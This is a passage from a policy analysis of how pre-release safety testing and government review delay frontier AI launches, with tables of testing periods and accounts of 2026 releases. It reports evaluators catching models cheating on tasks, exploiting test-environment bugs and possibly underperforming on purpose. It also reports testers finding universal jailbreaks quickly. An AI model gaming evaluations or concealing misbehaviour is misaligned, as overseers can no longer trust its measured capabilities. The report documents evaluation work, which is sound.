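OpenAI's June 2026 proposal would cap the delay by letting a developer launch if CAISI missed its deadline. The evaluation itself could then delay a release by no more than the statutory period, however long the queue at CAISI.

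The proposal leaves the length of the testing period to Congress. If Congress chose 30 days, the period would be about as long as the one in the June order, but companies could no longer decline it. They could overlap more of it with other work if the law let the period start before the final version was ready.

None of these proposals looks close to becoming law. At the end of September, Duball described Congress as at an impasse and reported that Trump still opposed federal legislation.

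### China's compulsory filing

China makes companies wait for the authorities before a public launch. Under its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and a filing if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The company applies to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, which forwards the application to the national office. Chinese compliance advisers commonly estimate that this takes three to six months for a large model, although the authorities do not publish average times. A related filing for algorithms has a limit of 30 working days, about six weeks, once the paperwork is complete. The tests for generative models focus on illegal and politically sensitive content, so these times are a poor guide to how long dangerous-capability tests would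 take. The measures exempt models not offered to the public, so a company's staff can keep using a model while its application is pending.

### The longest delay under each rule

The table's last column gives the longest delay each text could cause by its own terms. That delay would occur if a finished model waited for the whole period while the company had no other launch work to do.

| Rule | Does it bind? | Models covered | Testing period and clock | Who can block release | Longest delay on its face |
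|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14409 | No | Models above a classified cyber threshold | Up to 30 days, from government access to planned release to trusted partners | Nobody under the order, though agencies keep their other powers | 30 days until partners get the model; no limit on the wait until the public does |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The Act binds; the Code is optional | General-purpose models with systemic risk | At least 20 business days for most evaluations, from when evaluators can start work to the end of their analysis | The company, by its own criteria; the AI Office can restrict or withdraw a model | About 28 days if the model passes; no limit if it fails or the AI Office intervenes |
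| California SB 53 | Yes | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations | None; the report is due by deployment | Nobody under this law | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes, from January 2027 | Large developers' frontier models | None | Nobody under this law | None |
| OpenAI's June 2026 proposal | Not law | The most capable models | A period for Congress to set, ending when CAISI finishes or the deadline passes | Nobody after the deadline | The period Congress sets |
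| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Not law | Systems trained with more than 10^26 operations | No fixed length | The government, if the developer does not take part | No limit |
| China's generative AI filing | Yes | Public services that could influence opinion | No fixed length, from application to completed filing | The Cyberspace Administration | No limit; advisers estimate three to six months |

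A company that follows both the US order and the EU Code can run the two testing periods at the same time. The wait is 30 days if the government and the other evaluators start on the same day, and 58 days if they work one after the other. A two-week partner stage before the public launch would extend the longer wait to 72 days.

Under these texts, delays of several months could come only from the parts without a time limit. In the United States, those are the partner stage and the government's other powers. In Europe, they are repairs to a model that fails its assessment and orders from the AI Office.

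## How long tests have taken: the published record

Judging by published durations, outside testers have usually had between a few days and three weeks with a frontier model before its release. A few tests ran for a month or more. The US order and the EU Code describe periods of about four weeks, which is longer than most of the published durations.

miclchen collected most of these durations up to April 2026, leaving out any test whose length nobody had disclosed. OpenAI's system card confirms the dates for GPT-5.5, and METR's own report confirms those for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The GPT-5 dates and the figures for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 rest on miclchen's compilation. Future of Life Institute's *Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) adds what OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI disclosed, largely in answers to a survey, about the longest continuous access they gave any outside tester.

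In the table, "access" means how long a tester could use some version of the model before release, and "work" means how long the tester spent on the evaluation. Sources often give only one.

| Model and release | Tester | Access | Work | Subject | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Outside experts | Not stated; recruiting began 7 months before launch | Six months of testing in total | Broad probing and attacks | miclchen; The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* |
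| Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2024 | Unnamed groups | "A number of weeks" | Not stated | Not stated | miclchen |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Outside experts | About 2.5 months | Continued after launch | Model snapshots and safeguards | miclchen |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 9 days | 6 days | Autonomy, AI research | miclchen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Not stated | About 1 week | Autonomy | miclchen |
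| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Not stated | Autonomy | miclchen |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | Not stated | 15 days or 3 weeks | Autonomy | miclchen |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Unnamed groups | 3 to 5 weeks | Not stated | Autonomy, cyber, weapons, societal risks | Future of Life Institute |
| Grok-4, 2025 | Unnamed groups | More than 5 weeks | Not stated | Not stated | Future of Life Institute |
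| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Up to 4 weeks | 3 weeks | Autonomy, sabotage | miclchen |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Prompt-injection testers | Not stated | 2 weeks | Hidden instructions | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | Up to 7 days | Under a week | Misaligned behaviour | miclchen; Future of Life Institute |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Apollo Research | Under a week | Not stated | Deception | Charnock and colleagues |
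| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Up to 15 days | 2 weeks | Autonomy | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | Not stated | 8 days | Not stated | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | 1 week | At least 2–3 days of attacks on the model | Not stated | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | Not stated | Not stated | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | 1 week | Not stated | Not stated | miclchen |
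| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research | Less than 12 days | No formal assessment | Deception | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | Not stated | 8 days | Biology | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6, 2026 | Four private groups | More than a month | More than a month | Jailbreaks | OpenAI |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, 2026 | METR | 10 business days | Not stated | Autonomy | METR |

Seven of the 16 tests listed from o3 onwards lasted eight days or less, and only four gave testers more than three weeks of access. Six of the seven short tests were of Anthropic's models. That doesn't prove that Anthropic gives testers less time, because companies differ in what they publish. For example, OpenAI describes CAISI's and AISI's tests of GPT-5.5 without saying how long either took.

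The record also covers flagship models more than others. In its first year, UK AISI concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the best available. Companies also test other models less. Anthropic skipped expert attack sessions and trials with human participants for Claude Sonnet 5 because the model did not advance the frontier. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of outside testing for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, so there are no outside test times to report for them.

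### From GPT-4's six months to "days"

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that GPT-4 had six months of testing, while testers of the newer o3 model had only days. According to The Decoder's summary of the article, people involved in the work described less thorough tests and too few resources, and sources said that OpenAI was hurrying to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. Johannes Heidecke, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI said that automating tests had saved time.

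The six months OpenAI spent preparing GPT-4 for release are only a rough baseline for testing time, because they also included safety research and changes to the model. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, seven months before the launch, but did not say how long each of them had the model. In 2024, outside testing of GPT-4o began about two and a half months before the launch and continued for about six weeks after it.

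Some testers did get "only days" before April 2025. METR spent six days on o1-preview and had GPT-4.5 for seven days. But its work on o3 itself lasted 15 days according to OpenAI's system card and three weeks according to METR. The newspaper's sources may have been describing other testers or particular tests.

Published testing times since the newspaper's report have varied widely between testers, and none has come close to the earlier six months. METR's evaluations have taken two or three weeks, longer than it had with most earlier models. Government testers have had about a week or less with Anthropic's models, while the four private groups that attacked GPT-5.6's safeguards had more than a month. Evaluators complained to Axios that their access was shrinking. AISI's three working days with Opus 4.6 fit that complaint, but METR's ten business days with Mythos 5.1 do not.

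### GPT-5, step by step

OpenAI gave METR a first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025. METR worked on the evaluation for three weeks and shared preliminary results on 1 August. OpenAI released the model on 7 August.

The four weeks between first checkpoint and release contain 20 business days, the period the EU's Code gives as an example. METR had to finish its preliminary results sooner, because OpenAI needed time to read and respond to them before the launch.

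It is unclear whether METR kept its access until release day. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that the longest continuous access it gave any outside tester of GPT-5 was more than two weeks but no more than three. That matches METR's three weeks of work better than the four-week gap. OpenAI supplied early checkpoints and then final candidates, so perhaps no tester had any single version for the whole month.

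miclchen judged METR's window to be apparently the longest on record among recent models. The survey answers suggest otherwise, since Google DeepMind reported between three and five weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI more than five for Grok-4. Those answers are harder to check, because neither company named its testers.

Beth Barnes, who heads METR, said that better access and improved methods had allowed a more meaningful evaluation of GPT-5 than of past models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes two of the improvements. METR used automated review of GPT-5's reasoning to look for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming, and this review also caught many cases of cheating on tasks. OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about how it had trained the model and what it knew of the model's abilities. Neither improvement came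 simply from having more days, so the GPT-5 case is weak evidence for the value of extra time alone.

In the survey, OpenAI said that outside testers finished with GPT-5 after the company had deployed it broadly to its own staff, so their work could have delayed the public release but not the start of that internal use. xAI said that outside tests of Grok-4 ended before broad internal deployment. The company lost some internal use of the model if its staff had to wait for those tests, but it may have lost none if testers had early checkpoints while training continued.

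### What happened during two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR published a dated log of its work on this coding model, which makes it the clearest case of how testers spend their time.

| Date in November 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 | METR gets an early checkpoint |
| 5 | METR gets access to the model's reasoning and sends OpenAI its checklist of questions |
| 7 | METR gets a second checkpoint |
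| 10 | OpenAI answers the most critical questions |
| 11 | OpenAI tells METR that the second checkpoint is the final one |
| 12 | OpenAI warns that a bug may have affected that checkpoint and that METR should ideally repeat its tests |
| 14 | METR sends OpenAI a preliminary report |
| 19 | METR publishes the report as OpenAI releases the model |

METR collected almost all the results in the report after the bug warning, so the two-week evaluation depended mainly on runs from its last seven days. OpenAI received the preliminary version of the report only two days after the warning.

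METR could work this fast because it already had the tests. It used 90 tasks from an existing suite of 189, along with others, and had already estimated how long each takes a person, mostly by paying contractors to do them. The model's attempts need little human attention while they run, but checking them takes more. An automated monitor reviewed 385 runs for cheating and flagged 27, and METR's staff read those and confirmed cheating in 14. Counting those 14 as failures cut the estimated length of task that the model could complete half the time from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes.

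Other testers rely on preparation that the length of a test does not include. Anthropic tested Sonnet 5 on designing RNA sequences, with a budget of two hours per attempt, but the comparison group was 57 people whom Dyno Therapeutics had tested since 2018. OpenAI reports that its regular attack testers build up knowledge over many launches.

More computing power can also shorten testing. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, which would take 1,000 GPUs about a month or 10,000 GPUs about three days. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, discusses testing timelines separately by type of assessment and capability scenario. This seems sensible, because a single minimum period would give repeatable automated tests more time than they need but leave too little for tests that still have to be designed.

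### Short windows for government testers

Anthropic gave AISI an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025 and released the model on 29 September. The company called this "fairly short notice". AISI tested Opus 4.5 for eight days from 13 November, finishing about four days before the launch on 24 November. AISI had three working days with Opus 4.6. CAISI had a week with each Opus model.

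Three models are too few to establish a trend, and AISI may have run different tests on each. But they do show that a government institute with its own technical staff can get less testing time than a non-profit such as METR.

AISI may have had no time to test Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna before their launch on 22 September 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Neither company had confirmed the account to Kelly by publication.

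Insisting on both reviews would have delayed a company's launch. If the reports are right, the companies kept their launch date and went without AISI's review. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), citing the Telegraph, reports that the US government has since reversed the request, so developers can again give AISI early access.

### How much of the testing time could be delay

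The published duration of a test is an upper limit on the delay that the test alone could have caused. OpenAI gave METR what became the final checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 7 November and released the model on 19 November, so METR's testing cannot have delayed the release of a finished model by more than 12 days. The actual delay was probably much shorter, because OpenAI was still dealing with a possible bug on 12 November and would have had other launch work to do.

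The same reasoning gives a limit of 11 days for AISI's test of Opus 4.5, counted from the test's start to the model's release. For METR's work on GPT-5, the limit is below 28 days because OpenAI supplied later versions after the first checkpoint. These limits exclude any time a company spent waiting for a tester to become available or fixing what the tester found.

AISI and Apollo Research each had less than a week to test Sonnet 4.5. If they worked during the same week, as the dates suggest, their testing delayed the release by at most about a week.

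GPT-5.6 is the hardest case to interpret. OpenAI gave four private groups access on 3 June 2026, and they attacked its safeguards for more than a month. The company strengthened the safeguards as the groups reported problems, and says it dealt with all their findings before launch. Testing and repair overlapped, which takes less time than doing one after the other. The US government also delayed the release, so testing may have run longer than it would have without the delay.

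These durations show how much time testers were given, not how much a good test needs. Companies usually set the launch date, and testers fit their work in before it. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists the evaluations of GPT-5 and Opus 5.5 under the models' release dates, 7 August 2025 and 22 September 2026.

METR has sometimes published its reports after a model's release. Its report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet appeared in April 2025, after the model's February release, and its report on GPT-4o appeared almost three months after launch. Work that continues after a release does not delay it, but cannot change the decision to release.

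### What testers left undone

Lack of time clearly explains some gaps, such as the missing formal assessment of Opus 4.6 by Apollo Research.

METR wanted to check whether different software around GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would make the model more capable. The two alternatives it tried seemed to do worse than its usual setup, but METR could not complete a like-for-like comparison during the assessment. It attributes this partly to its infrastructure, so a later launch alone might not have solved the problem. METR also examined the model's reasoning in 81 transcripts and hopes to do this for all its main tests in future.

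METR had considered whether GPT-5 might sabotage work inside OpenAI, but it did not repeat that assessment for the newer model. It said a convincing answer might require much deeper cooperation with the developer, which an extra two weeks with the model alone would not provide.

SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, a period with six weekdays. It measured the model's knowledge of biology, gave it practical tasks and questioned it by hand. According to OpenAI, SecureBio did not systematically test whether users could get around the safeguards, so it could not say how well they would hold up against a highly motivated attacker. The model also refused so many requests in one set of tasks that SecureBio could learn only a limited amount from them. The checkpoints SecureBio tested differed slightly from the released model, and it planned to repeat its evaluations on that model.

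AISI's work on the same model is more relevant to compulsory testing. Its experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a single attack that works on many different forbidden requests. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not confirm that the final version worked because the copy it received had a configuration problem.

OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 without that confirmation. If a rule had required it, OpenAI would have had to supply a corrected copy and wait for AISI to retest it at the end of the release cycle, when there is little time left to absorb a delay.

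Even several retests may not produce a clean result. AISI found universal jailbreaks in the cyber domain in each of several rounds of testing GPT-5.6's safeguards, often within hours. Before launch, OpenAI worked to fix the specific jailbreaks AISI had reported, but AISI expected further attacks to turn up similar ones. Requiring that testers find no jailbreaks could delay a release indefinitely, whereas developers could meet a requirement that attacks be slow and costly enough. The standard for passing could affect the release date more than the length of the first test.

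A test can also fail to measure what it is meant to. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than it had found with any other public model under the same setup. The model exploited bugs in the test environment and found hidden answers. METR tried three ways of dealing with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated length of task the model completes half the time |
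|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours, with a range of 5 to 40 |
| Discard them | 71 hours, with a range of 13 to 11,400 |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the general trend that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. More runs of the same tasks would probably have produced more cheating. METR would have needed clearer instructions or tasks that were harder to exploit. These take time to prepare, but they can be prepared between releases.

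METR also noted that if later models misbehave less visibly, they may have improved or may have learned to avoid detection. According to METR, telling the two apart requires deep access to the company's internal systems and can't be done in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation.

### Longer tests and changing models

Charnock and colleagues found that the time outside evaluators get ranges from none before release to more than 20 business days. More time makes them less likely to miss a dangerous ability or raise a false alarm. A false alarm could lead a company to spend time fixing a problem that does not exist, so a few extra days of testing might occasionally lead to an earlier release.

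AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, supports a testing period similar to the EU's. As miclchen quotes it, testers often need at least 20 business days for a substantially new system. Most of the tests in the published record were shorter, including nearly all of those by METR, AISI and CAISI. However, many of the models tested were incremental updates, which may need less time than the standard estimates.

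A drawback of longer periods, raised by Charnock and colleagues, is that the model may change during testing. For example, if METR had wanted 20 weekdays with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before the model's release on 19 November, it would have had to start on 22 October and spend the first 12 of those weekdays on versions older than the final checkpoint. If METR had instead waited for the final checkpoint on 7 November and then taken 20 weekdays, OpenAI could not have released the model until 5 December, 16 days later than it did.

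Starting early and repeating the most sensitive tests at the end would avoid most of that delay. This works only if the company says which version is final and leaves time for the repeats. METR learned on 11 November that it had been testing the final version for four days. The next day, it learned that it should ideally start its tests again.

Charnock and colleagues also want evaluators to keep access to a model version after newer ones replace it, so that others can repeat the tests. This would make results easier to verify but no more current. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model, the software around it or the way people use it can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that auditors state the conditions under which a finding holds and withdraw it when those conditions change.

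They would also divide the work by how fast its subject changes. Auditors would examine a company's governance and safety culture in depth at regular intervals, review major changes such as new releases as they happen, and monitor the fastest-changing parts automatically. The deep reviews could then take months without holding up a model, as METR's periodic company-wide risk reports do, and the tests before each launch could cover mainly what is new.

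## Releases the US government held up in 2026

Two interventions by the US government in June 2026 provide more direct evidence of delay than the published length of a test, which only limits how much delay the test could have caused. Officials asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to a small group of customers, and the public got the model 13 days after that group did. The Commerce Department also forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 just after their launch, and the public went without Fable 5 for 19 days.

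No law required testing in either case. The OpenAI case is the better guide to what a testing requirement might do, because the government acted before the public launch.

### GPT-5.6: 13 days with approved customers only

GPT-5.6 is a family of three models. Sol is the most capable, and Terra and Luna are cheaper. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) reports that two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit the launch. Axios calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. Its source said officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate.

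| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About late May | OpenAI begins previewing the model to the government |
| 3 June | Four private groups start attacking the safeguards |
| 24 June | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discusses the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick |
| 25 June | Altman tells staff about the limited launch |
| 26 June | About 20 approved companies get the model |
| 7 July | OpenAI announces a public launch after a reported "green light" |
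| 9 July | The public gets the model |

Some outsiders therefore used GPT-5.6 before 26 June, but only as testers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives the private groups' start date. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports the month of government previews but doesn't specify how much of it was hands-on testing and how much was meetings.

The government used no legal power to restrict GPT‑5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the limited preview as a response to a government request, and Executive Order 14409 makes testing voluntary. After reports that the government had approved the release, a White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release a model, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

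OpenAI probably had limited choice about staggering the rollout of its most powerful model. The Commerce Department had forced Anthropic's models offline two weeks earlier, so OpenAI had reason to fear the consequences of refusing. Altman told staff in a memo, which The Information obtained, that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". In its public post, OpenAI said only that it had shared its partners' participation with the government. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) describes a process in which OpenAI sent names and officials gave feedback.

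### What officials were reviewing

CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington, where they stayed to answer questions, according to Axios. Lutnick also wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. The release may therefore have had to wait for several agencies, although no public timetable shows whether they worked in parallel.

CAISI's results are not public. A few days after the June order, officials reportedly told the agency to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. The public evidence about GPT-5.6 therefore comes from OpenAI and from other testers whose findings OpenAI summarised.

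Their results give some support to the government's concern. In AISI's tests, Sol completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. AISI cautioned that its test networks were simpler than real ones. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, found a smaller improvement, with Sol succeeding in 28% of attempts at its long attack scenarios, about three percentage points more than GPT-5.5. OpenAI found that Sol could not carry out a complete attack on well-protected software without help.

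The safeguards were a more obvious reason for caution, since AISI kept finding universal jailbreaks. OpenAI defended better against the best attack from its own automated search, which succeeded on 10% of a set of hacking tasks at first and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

### How much later the public got GPT-5.6

The public waited 13 days longer than the first customers for GPT-5.6, but how much delay the government's request added depends on what OpenAI would have done without it. OpenAI had given no exact launch date, though on 11 June Windows Report expected a release that month (*GPT-5.6 Could Release This Month, Exact Date Unclear for Now*). The German broadcaster DW says OpenAI postponed the launch in June, and Xinhua's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 AI model family* (2026) also describes the rollout as delayed.

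OpenAI might have staged the release anyway. According to Axios, it had expected that it might need to do so, but not that it would be limited to about 20 customers, each approved by the government. In its post, the company justified a phased release on safety grounds, saying that tests cannot cover every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. OpenAI also wanted to use the preview to learn how often its safeguards blocked legitimate work.

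Roytburg and Nolan report that on 26 June OpenAI said human experts would spend two more weeks attacking the safeguards before launch. The public launch came on 9 July, one day before those two weeks were up. If OpenAI needed those tests in any case, the government's request may not have delayed the public launch at all.

| What OpenAI would have done without the request | Added delay for the public |
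|---|---|
| Released the model to everyone on 26 June | 13 days |
| Given selected customers a one-week head start | 6 days |
| Finished two more weeks of safeguard tests first | None |

The two weeks of tests may have been a result of the request. The public launch was already on hold, so OpenAI could test for longer without delaying it further. The private groups did at least part of their testing during the preview.

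The added delay could also exceed 13 days if the earlier talks had already pushed back the preview. Altman said OpenAI made "many changes" during its discussions with the government (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*), but he didn't say what they were. Safeguard improvements might have taken days or weeks, while changes to the customer list might have taken a few hours.

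The period is much longer, about six weeks, if counted from the first previews. The government had known about the model for about a month when the preview began, and the public launch came almost two weeks later. This resembles the sequence in the June order, with government access first and trusted partners second. But OpenAI was still testing and strengthening its safeguards for much of that time, so not all of it was delay.

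OpenAI accepted the arrangement as the quickest route to a public launch but said it should not become the "long-term default", arguing that such a process keeps useful tools from developers, businesses and foreign partners, including people who defend computer systems. Altman was more positive after the launch. He told CNBC that government testing was good if the process was "understandable, fair and quick", and that he expected the next review to go much more smoothly.

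### Fable 5 and Mythos 5: withdrawn after launch

Anthropic launched Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and had to withdraw it three days later, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026). The US government, AISI and several private groups had already tested its safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says these testers and its own teams spent thousands of hours testing in the weeks before launch and found no universal jailbreak.

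| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Weeks before 9 June | US, British and private testers attack Fable 5's safeguards |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts both models, and Anthropic suspends them for everyone |
| 26 June | The government lets a small group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the restrictions |
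| 1 July | Anthropic restores access to both models |

The Commerce Department issued the directive because of a reported weakness in Fable 5's safeguards. It acted under export controls, which limit who may receive a sensitive technology. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known use of those powers in this way.

The directive barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so the company cut off all users. The ban also covered Anthropic's foreign employees (Fortune, 2026), so it could interfere with work inside the company, whereas the request to OpenAI concerned its customers.

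The directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on a Friday, after the company had already launched, and left it no time to prepare. A testing window, by contrast, gives an evaluator time with a model before its release, and the company can plan other launch work around it.

Fable 5's launch was therefore not delayed, but the public could use the model for only about three of its first 22 days. Bove (2026) puts the interruption at two weeks, though by Anthropic's dates it lasted 19 days. The first Mythos 5 users waited about 14 days.

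The interruption is still useful evidence of how long repairs and retesting can take once a government has objected. Anthropic added a new classifier, and CAISI tested the improved safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that, according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers called the safeguards "extraordinarily strong". The classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often, and the system passed those requests to an older model, Opus 4.8.

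Officials and Anthropic spent some of the 19 days negotiating. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic made several promises, including to look for and address security risks. The published dates do not separate the time engineers needed for the repair from the time spent negotiating.

Finding the weakness before launch might have meant doing the same work earlier, so that Anthropic launched later but avoided an abrupt withdrawal. This is a limited argument for more testing, because government testers had already examined the safeguards. Either they missed the weakness, or officials later decided it mattered more than the testers had thought. Either way, taking part in pre-deployment testing did not protect Anthropic from a later order.

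### The case for the restrictions and the case against

The government blamed the company's conduct as well as its model. A senior official said Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems had led to the export controls, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. David Sacks, an investor who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, argued that Anthropic had alarmed Washington in April by describing an earlier Mythos model as, in effect, a cyber weapon, though he granted that the warning had some truth to it.

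Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and that other public models already offered the same level of ability. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts. It also said the government's letter gave no details of the national security concern.

Some independent experts agreed that the technical case was weak. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, quotes Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford and an executive at an AI security company. Stamos had reviewed an analysis of the research on Fable by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud computing backer, and found no risk beyond those other public models pose. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without the government's evidence. CAISI's praise for the new safeguards shows they were strong, but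 not that the old ones were too weak for release.

Anthropic also warned that removing every model with a narrow weakness would halt almost all frontier releases. The public release of GPT-5.6 supports this, because it went ahead despite the universal jailbreaks AISI found, which are more serious than narrow ones. Officials may have known something about Fable 5 that explains the difference, but judging by the public record, they did not hold both companies to one clear standard.

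Other critics objected to the process itself. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that political appointees were deciding company by company who could use a new model. Roytburg and Nolan quote Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, who called the government's approach "effectively a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said the approach had no consistent rules.

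Unpredictable conditions also make a release hard to schedule, because officials may set them only after seeing the finished model. The White House responds that testing is voluntary and companies choose their own dates. That is accurate about the June order, but harder to reconcile with a directive that took a model off the market in an evening.

The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a national security risk after the company raised concerns about the use of AI in war, and Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Claude. Anthropic was fighting the designation in court. O'Brien describes Anthropic's relationship with the administration as more contentious than OpenAI's, so another company with the same weakness might have got its model back sooner, or never lost it.

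### Reviews since the August framework

The White House finished its voluntary testing framework at the start of August, which made it possible to check Altman's prediction of a smoother process. The check would require the dates when officials received a later model and finished testing it.

The most relevant records are the 28 withheld messages to AI companies about trusted partners. The earliest date, 25 June, is the day before GPT-5.6 went to its first customers, so the first messages probably concerned that launch. The latest, 17 September, is five days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

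Officials were therefore still clearing partners by name more than six weeks after they finished the framework. This suggests that customer-by-customer approval continued after GPT-5.6, even though OpenAI had called it a short-term step. The list of withheld messages gives no review times for GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra, Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, so it does not show whether approval was slow.

Launch dates don't show whether the government reviewed a model or how long a review took. OpenAI's *GPT-6.1 Terra in ChatGPT Work, Codex, and the API* (2026) dates the model's release to 26 October. Officials could have had such a model for a month before launch, or not at all if its cyber capabilities fell below the classified threshold. A late launch doesn't prove a slow review either, because companies sometimes hold models back themselves, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

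Any review that began under the finished framework could have delayed the September launches by at most 53 days, because the framework document is dated 31 July and the three models came out on 22 September. The actual delay may have been much shorter. The limit does not apply if a review began earlier, under the informal process.

### CAISI's capacity

Longer waits would be more likely if CAISI had more models than it could test. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, or about two a month if it did nearly all of them after signing its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024.

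If five companies each finished a model every 60 days, CAISI would need to complete two and a half evaluations a month, slightly more than its past pace. The comparison is rough because an evaluation may be a quick check of a public model or several weeks of work on an unreleased one. CAISI's output also depends on how many people each test needs and whether it can reuse old tests.

In late June CAISI had two urgent jobs at once, because it was testing Fable 5's new safeguards while officials were also reviewing GPT-5.6. The Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on Fable 5 on 30 June, and OpenAI received clearance for GPT-5.6 a week later. These dates fit a small team that finished one job before starting the other, but they also fit two separate teams whose work took different amounts of time, so they don't prove that GPT-5.6 waited in a queue.

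OpenAI probably got through its review faster because it kept experts in Washington. Its chief executive was also talking directly to Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. A smaller developer might lack both spare staff and access to senior officials, so its questions could take longer to resolve. If testing were compulsory for many companies, OpenAI's review time could therefore be a poor guide to how long the others would need.

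### The order of American and British tests

The order in which governments test a model can also affect its release. Before September, American and British testers could test a model during the same weeks. Anthropic lists both among the groups that attacked Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and OpenAI gave Britain's AISI early access to GPT-5.6 while the US government was examining it.

In September, the White House reportedly asked that US authorities test models before AISI did. The two tests would then have run one after the other instead of in parallel. Judging by the published lengths of AISI's tests of Anthropic's models, waiting for AISI could have added about a week to a launch.

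Anthropic and OpenAI apparently did not delay their 22 September launches by that week. If the reports are right, the request only shortened AISI's access.

Since the reported reversal in October, companies can again have both institutes test at the same time, which gives AISI a chance to report problems before launch without adding the full length of its test to the schedule. If AISI's test had been compulsory in September, the companies could not have skipped it to keep their launch date. They would have had to delay the launch or persuade the two governments to test in parallel.

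### What a few cases can establish

The US government restricted the release of GPT-5.6 for about two weeks without a law that required testing. It also interrupted the release of Fable 5 for almost three weeks after the model had launched. A more serious flaw in a model could have taken much longer to fix.

Two cases are too few to establish a typical delay, especially since people noticed them because something unusual had happened. A review that finished on time would attract little attention, and its dates might never become public, so an average of the reported cases would probably overstate the delay from a routine review.

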